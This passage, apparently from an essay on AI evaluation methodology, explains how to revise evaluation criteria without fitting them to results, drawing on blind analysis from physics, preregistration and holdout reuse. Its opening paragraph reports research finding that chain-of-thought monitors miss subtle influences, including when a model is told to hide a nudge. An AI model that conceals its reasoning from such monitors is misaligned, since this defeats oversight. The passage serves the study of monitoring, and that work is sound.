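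The two results are compatible if an influence can slightly bias many reasoning steps without taking up a step of its own, as the professor's hint did in Macar and colleagues' experiment. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when a model has to spend several consecutive steps on the influence itself. A test with complex clues is therefore weak evidence of whether a monitor would notice a bias in a hiring decision. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, found that in two of four settings, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower when the prompt contained only a casual nudge than when it told the model to follow the nudge and hide it. A developer that registers its detector but not the kind of influence it will test could still choose the test that makes its monitoring look best.

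## Changing a criterion without bending it to the result

A developer may realise, after its monitor has passed, that the registered test used only the influences easiest to catch. Keeping that test would be foolish, but outsiders have little reason to trust a replacement that the developer chose after seeing the scores.

A revision is legitimate if the reason for it would have held whatever the result, and if the verdict under the old criterion stays on record. The developer's reason meets the first condition, because a test that misses subtle influences is inadequate whether the monitor passes or fails it. Calling the tasks unrepresentative doesn't meet it if the same person would have accepted those tasks after a better score. The second condition lets readers see how much the revision changed the verdict, and reject the revision if they disagree with it.

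Whether a team followed its plan isn't enough to judge its evaluation. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* points out that departing from a plan can remove a statistical flaw or add choices that depend on the data, and that following a plan strictly can lock in a mistake.

### A bug found because the score looked wrong

In the earlier example, a team's model scored 48 out of 100, and the level of concern was 60. Someone reread the 52 answers marked wrong, found that 13 were correct, and raised the score to 61. The reason for the change is sound, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on the total score.

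But nobody reread the 48 answers marked right. Suppose 5 of them were wrong. A full check would give 48 + 13 − 5 = 56, which is below the level of concern. A team hoping for a lower score might have reread only the answers marked right and reported 43. Every correction in all three versions is valid, and the totals differ only because of which answers were reread. The first condition therefore has to cover the search for errors as well as their correction.

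Richard Feynman described this habit among researchers who measured the charge of the electron after Robert Millikan. He said they searched for mistakes when their number was well above Millikan's and looked less hard when it was close (quoted in Golub, 2023, *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*). They could have done this even if every correction they made was valid.

A team that finds a bug after a disappointing result usually wouldn't have looked for it if the result had been welcome. The team should still fix the bug, but it should then search the rest of the answers just as hard, including those of any other models in the comparison. Better still, it can plan to check a random sample of answers marked right and answers marked wrong before anyone sees the total score.

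A scoring bug can also favor the researchers who find it. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) built a system that decides whether a language model should trust a retrieved document or its own memory. They scored each method by the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. After reading the scores from a preregistered test, they found that their scorer kept only the text before the first vertical bar in an answer. When a question asked for a dose, the Llama model they used for comparison might write "Piqray | 300 MG", and the scorer would keep the drug's name and discard the dose.

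The comparison model scored −70.2 under the registered rule and −40.2 after the bug was corrected. The paper's own system scored about −29 both times, so the correction cut its lead from about 41 points to about 11. The paper reported both scores and labelled the corrected one post hoc. Because the correction weakened the paper's own result, it is easier to trust than one that saved a failing result.

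### Amendments written before the data are read

A dated amendment prevents people from fitting a change to the results if they write it before reading the data it affects. Li registered four criteria for a model that reads reports of medical trials, and the model met all four, but nearly half of its training articles had licences that might not permit an open release. Li trained a second model on the other articles and, before that model had made any test predictions, filed an amendment applying the same four criteria to it. The second model also met all four, although its accuracy was 1.4 percentage points lower than the first model's.

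The licensing problem would have existed even if the first model had failed, and Li reports both models' results side by side. Still, the second test was less independent than the first because Li had already seen results on the same questions.

Pham Van and Tran amended their plan because of a different measurement flaw. An early scoring rule had accepted any answer that contained a correct name. The part of their system that chose the final answer had been trained with the same rule and had learned to prefer long answers listing several names. Under a stricter rule, the system's score on their development questions fell from 48.9 to 19.2 with one model, while the scores of competing methods changed by a few points.

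They had found this flaw on other data, and their system had also failed an earlier preregistered test. Less than a day after freezing the plan for the next test, they added stricter scoring and a retrained component, but kept the old component and all the original measures. They say they had checked only that the test was running properly and hadn't read any answers or scores. Outsiders have to take their word for that, but wouldn't have to if an independent party had held the outputs until the amendment was public.

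Amending a criterion can't keep a test independent of its results once the researchers have read them. Pham Van and Tran later built another version of their system to fix the vertical-bar problem, and they don't count the test that exposed the problem as evidence for that version, which would need to be tested on new data.

### When one deviation downgrades every claim

Some plans also specify what happens if researchers depart from them. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) studied harnesses (the prompts, settings and retry rules around a model). Their fourth study used an automatic search to improve a harness, with examples in which either the two answers were equally common or one was four times as common as the other. In all four comparisons, the harnesses found with the unbalanced examples recognised the rarer answer less often.

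Xu and Chen had promised in their registration to commit a hash of every prompt before the first call of the replication stage. Their software wrote each prompt just before sending it, so it saved the hashes too late. They disclosed this beforehand as a change that affected no prompt or analysis, and did not record it as a deviation. After they had read the results, Codex, an AI coding agent, concluded in a review that their rules did count it as a deviation. Under the same rules, any recorded deviation made every claim in the study descriptive, so none could count as confirmed.

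Xu and Chen accepted this and reran the analysis. All 8,426 numbers stayed the same, but the labels changed. Five of the twelve claims had met their criteria before the downgrade, and none now counts as a confirmed result. Xu and Chen concede that adopting the stricter reading was "a decision taken with the outcome in view".

The rule was written down before the results, so it meets the first condition. It is harder to know whether the researchers would have enforced it after a different outcome. If all twelve claims had failed, enforcing the rule would have lost them no successes and might have made the failure look less severe. Enforcing it actually lost them five successes, so self-interest is a poor explanation for their decision.

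The rule was probably too blunt, because it treated a late hash as seriously as a changed pass mark. A penalty this heavy also gives researchers a reason to leave deviations unrecorded, and most of the psychologists checked in *Comparing dream to reality* had left out at least some of theirs. Li instead lists each deviation next to its effect on the results. For example, using a different software build had no effect, but failing to train one candidate model prevented a planned comparison. This gives readers more information, but it relies on the author to judge the effects honestly.

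### Hiding the result while the method changes

Researchers can keep improving a method without bending it to the result if they can't see how each change affects the result. In blind analysis, they work on altered data until they have settled on a method. In a *Nature* essay, the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for other sciences to use blind analysis more widely, according to Stanford News (2015).

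Golub describes how KTeV, a particle physics experiment, hid the quantity it was measuring:

hidden value = ±1 × true value + C

The software chose the sign and the constant C at random and kept both secret. Suppose an evaluation team did the same with a score of 48%, using a plus sign and a C of 17. The team would see 65. If it then excluded runs in which the model's browser had crashed, and saw 67, it would know that the exclusion had changed the score by two points. It wouldn't know whether the score had gone up or down, because the sign was hidden, or whether the real score was above or below 60. The team wouldn't search harder for bugs in unwelcome results, because it couldn't tell which results were unwelcome.

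Physicists can also hide the part of the data where a discovery would appear. *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics* (2021) recounts that, before the discovery of the Higgs boson, they approved and fixed their selection rules without looking at that region. They could do this because they had good predictions of what they would see with and without the particle, and earlier experiments had narrowed down where to look. Evaluators rarely have predictions that good for a new model.

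Psychologists have combined blinding with preregistration. In *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule*, an analyst working on blinded data found an inconsistency in the registered plan and fixed it. The analysis remained confirmatory because the analyst couldn't have known which fix would favour the hypothesis. After unblinding the data, the researchers found a typing error in the code that labelled the experimental conditions. They argued that correcting it did no harm because only one correction was possible. That is a good defence of the correction, but they might have had less reason to reread the code if the result had been different.

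Golub thinks blind analysis has little place in physics. One argument for blind analysis is that past measurements of several quantities were closer to the averages published at the time than to today's values, so physicists may have stopped looking for errors once their results agreed with earlier ones. Golub replies that the values shifted when precision improved greatly, which suggests that a new technique had replaced an old one. The measurements fit either explanation, since laboratories that use the same technique may share its errors.

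Golub's complaints about the drawbacks of blinding are more convincing. KTeV had to reveal the sign early because its physicists could not fully assess their errors without it. Blinding can also delay the discovery of something unexpected in the hidden data. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) warns that a blind analysis usually takes longer, and Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* notes that it needs at least two parties, one to alter the data and another to analyse them.

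Blinding is also limited when AI evaluators read transcripts one at a time. Golub quotes the physicists Klein and Roodman, who support blinding but concede that their methods don't work when people identify signals by inspecting individual events. Someone who reads 50 transcripts to find out why a model failed can count the successes and learn the result that blinding was meant to hide. A colleague could remove the models' names and mix in transcripts from other models, but the reader might still recognize a model by its phrasing.

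Physicists disagree about what they may change after unblinding their data. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* gives an unwritten rule that nothing should change before publication unless people would think you stupid for leaving it alone, for example if every apparent sign of dark matter arrived at midnight on the same weekend of each month. Klein and Roodman say that nobody has to publish an analysis they know to be wrong. One group measuring gravity published its original blind result and, later, an improved analysis. Golub considers this a case of publishing an analysis known to be wrong, but publishing both results let readers see the first answer and the effect of the improvements.

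### Exploring on one part of the data

A team that can't work blind can study some of its data freely, settle the criterion, and then apply it to the rest. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) adds that a fully blind result must leave out the data used to develop the method. Including them would mean counting cases the criterion was designed to fit.

Using half of the tasks for exploration makes the final estimate less precise. With 400 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. With the remaining 200, it is about 7 points. The team can also use the second half as a test only once. If it reads those results, revises the criterion and tests it on the same tasks again, the new result is exploratory.

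Cynthia Dwork and colleagues devised a way to reuse a held-out set, described in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The analyst works freely on a training set but can put questions to the held-out set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. A question might be what share of answers a new scoring rule passes. For each one, the algorithm does the following:

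1. It calculates the answer on both sets.
2. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added to the comparison, it returns the training answer.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added, and deducts one from a budget of B such answers.
4. It stops when the budget runs out.

An analyst whose scoring rule works equally well on the training set and the held-out set learns almost nothing about the held-out items. If the rule has overfitted the training set, the analyst finds that out, but gets only an approximate figure and uses up some of the budget.

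The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. Replacing a single held-out item can change the probability of any sequence of answers by at most a factor of

e^(2B / σn)

where n is the number of held-out items and σ sets the amount of noise. If no single item has much influence on what the analyst sees, the analyst can't tailor a rule to the quirks of those items. With 10,000 items, a budget of 10 and noise of about 2 percentage points, the factor is about 1.1. With 200 items it is about 150, which is almost no guarantee.

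Thresholdout is better suited to large automated benchmarks than to dangerous-capability tests, which often have only a few hundred tasks. Even on large benchmarks, its guaranteed accuracy may be poor. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) derives a limit on the error in Thresholdout's answers. With a threshold of 4 points and 95% confidence, that limit is at least about 18 points, although typical errors should be much smaller. Thresholdout also can't show whether a scoring rule measures the right thing.

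### Changes planned in advance

Researchers running an adaptive clinical trial write down beforehand which changes they may make and what would trigger them. They might stop early if a drug clearly works, drop a dose that does nothing, or recruit more patients if results vary more than expected. They also correct for the extra chances of success that come from testing more than once. Testing at the 5% level halfway through a trial and again at the end would produce a false positive about 8.3% of the time. Using a cut-off of 2.9% both times brings the overall rate back to 5%. An independent committee usually reviews the interim results so that the doctors treating patients don't see them.

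Li's criterion for calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy) included a small adjustment of this kind. The limit on the average error was 5 percentage points, or higher if a perfectly calibrated model could plausibly exceed 5 points by luck. In simulations, luck alone could plausibly produce an error of only 1.8 points, so the limit stayed at 5. Li's model had an error of 1.7 points.

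A plan can also assign a conclusion to each outcome. *Located but Not Releasable* tested whether editing a small model's internal activity would make it use causal information that it held but ignored. A detector was supposed to trigger the edit, but it never did in the 2,400 cases that needed it, so the test failed without showing whether the edit would have worked. An amendment then removed the detector and stated, before the new run, what each possible result would mean. The edit reduced the model's bias from 0.38 to 0.26, far from the required 0.08. Under the amendment, this meant that edits of this type were not enough and ruled out a planned follow-up experiment.

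The failure of the first test was originally explained in the log as the edit disturbing the model without helping it. A later entry corrected that explanation, because the edit had never been made. The test was still recorded as a failure, and readers can see both explanations.

Planning changes takes more work than planning a single analysis, because researchers have to calculate how each permitted change affects the error rate. They also can't plan for problems they don't foresee. An evaluator can easily write "if more than 5% of runs crash, repair the tool and rerun every task", but might not foresee that the scorer will discard everything after a vertical bar.

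### Reporting every defensible choice

In a multiverse analysis, the evaluator runs every defensible combination of choices and publishes all the results, instead of choosing a single criterion after the fact. For the model that solved 9 of 50 tasks and refused 10, a reader would see that the verdict depended on how the evaluator counted refusals.

Several teams can explore the choices independently, as 120 did in a project on religion and well-being. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and colleagues report that all but three teams found a clear positive link between the two, but only 65% found that the link was clearly stronger in countries where being religious is more normal. The teams chose different survey questions and different factors to adjust for. Changing the criterion afterwards would hardly matter for the first conclusion, which holds under almost any reasonable choice, but could easily change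 the second.

The result of a multiverse analysis still depends on which analyses someone chooses to include. A developer could add ten near-identical lenient scorings and then announce that most analyses show the model is safe. A simple count also gives every analysis equal weight, though some may be much better than others. *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* therefore advises the lead team to preregister how it will handle and report the results.

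A company deciding whether to release a model also needs a rule for what to do when some defensible scorings cross the threshold and others don't. It could require safeguards if any of them does, which would be cautious but would produce more false alarms. Requiring a majority to cross would produce fewer, but people could then sway the decision by adding scorings that favor the result they want.

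### Giving the decision to someone else

An outside adjudicator with no stake in the result can decide whether a change is legitimate. The adjudicator should see the proposed change and the reason for it, but not the score, and should rule before learning whom the change helps.

STAR, a nuclear physics collaboration, used a similar arrangement among its own members, described in *Methods for a blind analysis of isobar data* (2019). Before the first stage of unblinding, analysts documented their methods and their rules for excluding data. A committee vetted their code before each stage. After the final stage, a review checked that the frozen code had produced the results. The few experts who needed unaltered data to calibrate the detector took no part in the blind analyses.

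The same approach may prevent arguments between researchers with opposing interests. In *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*, Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025) suggest removing the key effect from a replication study's data while leaving the rest intact. The original researchers and the replicators could then agree on outliers and data quality before either side knew how those decisions would affect the result.

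Adjudication takes time, and the adjudicator needs enough access to recognize a bad reason for changing a criterion. STAR's committee could read the analysts' code, whereas an AI company may show an outsider only a summary. A company that chooses and pays its adjudicator can replace one who refuses too often. The adjudicator can only advise if the company can overrule the decision, as it can when it revises its own safety policy.

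| Procedure | Problem it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dated amendment | The plan has a flaw, and nobody has read the affected data | Whether anyone looked early |
| Blind analysis | People search harder for errors in unwelcome results | Transcripts can reveal the result; surprises after unblinding |
| Separate exploration and confirmation data | The criterion may fit the cases that inspired it | Less precision; the confirmation data work only once |
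| Reusable holdout | Repeated testing wears out the held-out data | Small test sets; whether the measure is valid |
| Changes planned in advance | The right next step depends on early results | Problems nobody foresaw |
| Multiverse analysis | Several criteria are defensible | Which ones to include, and how to act on mixed results |
| Outside adjudicator | The person proposing the change has a stake in it | The adjudicator's access, independence and authority |
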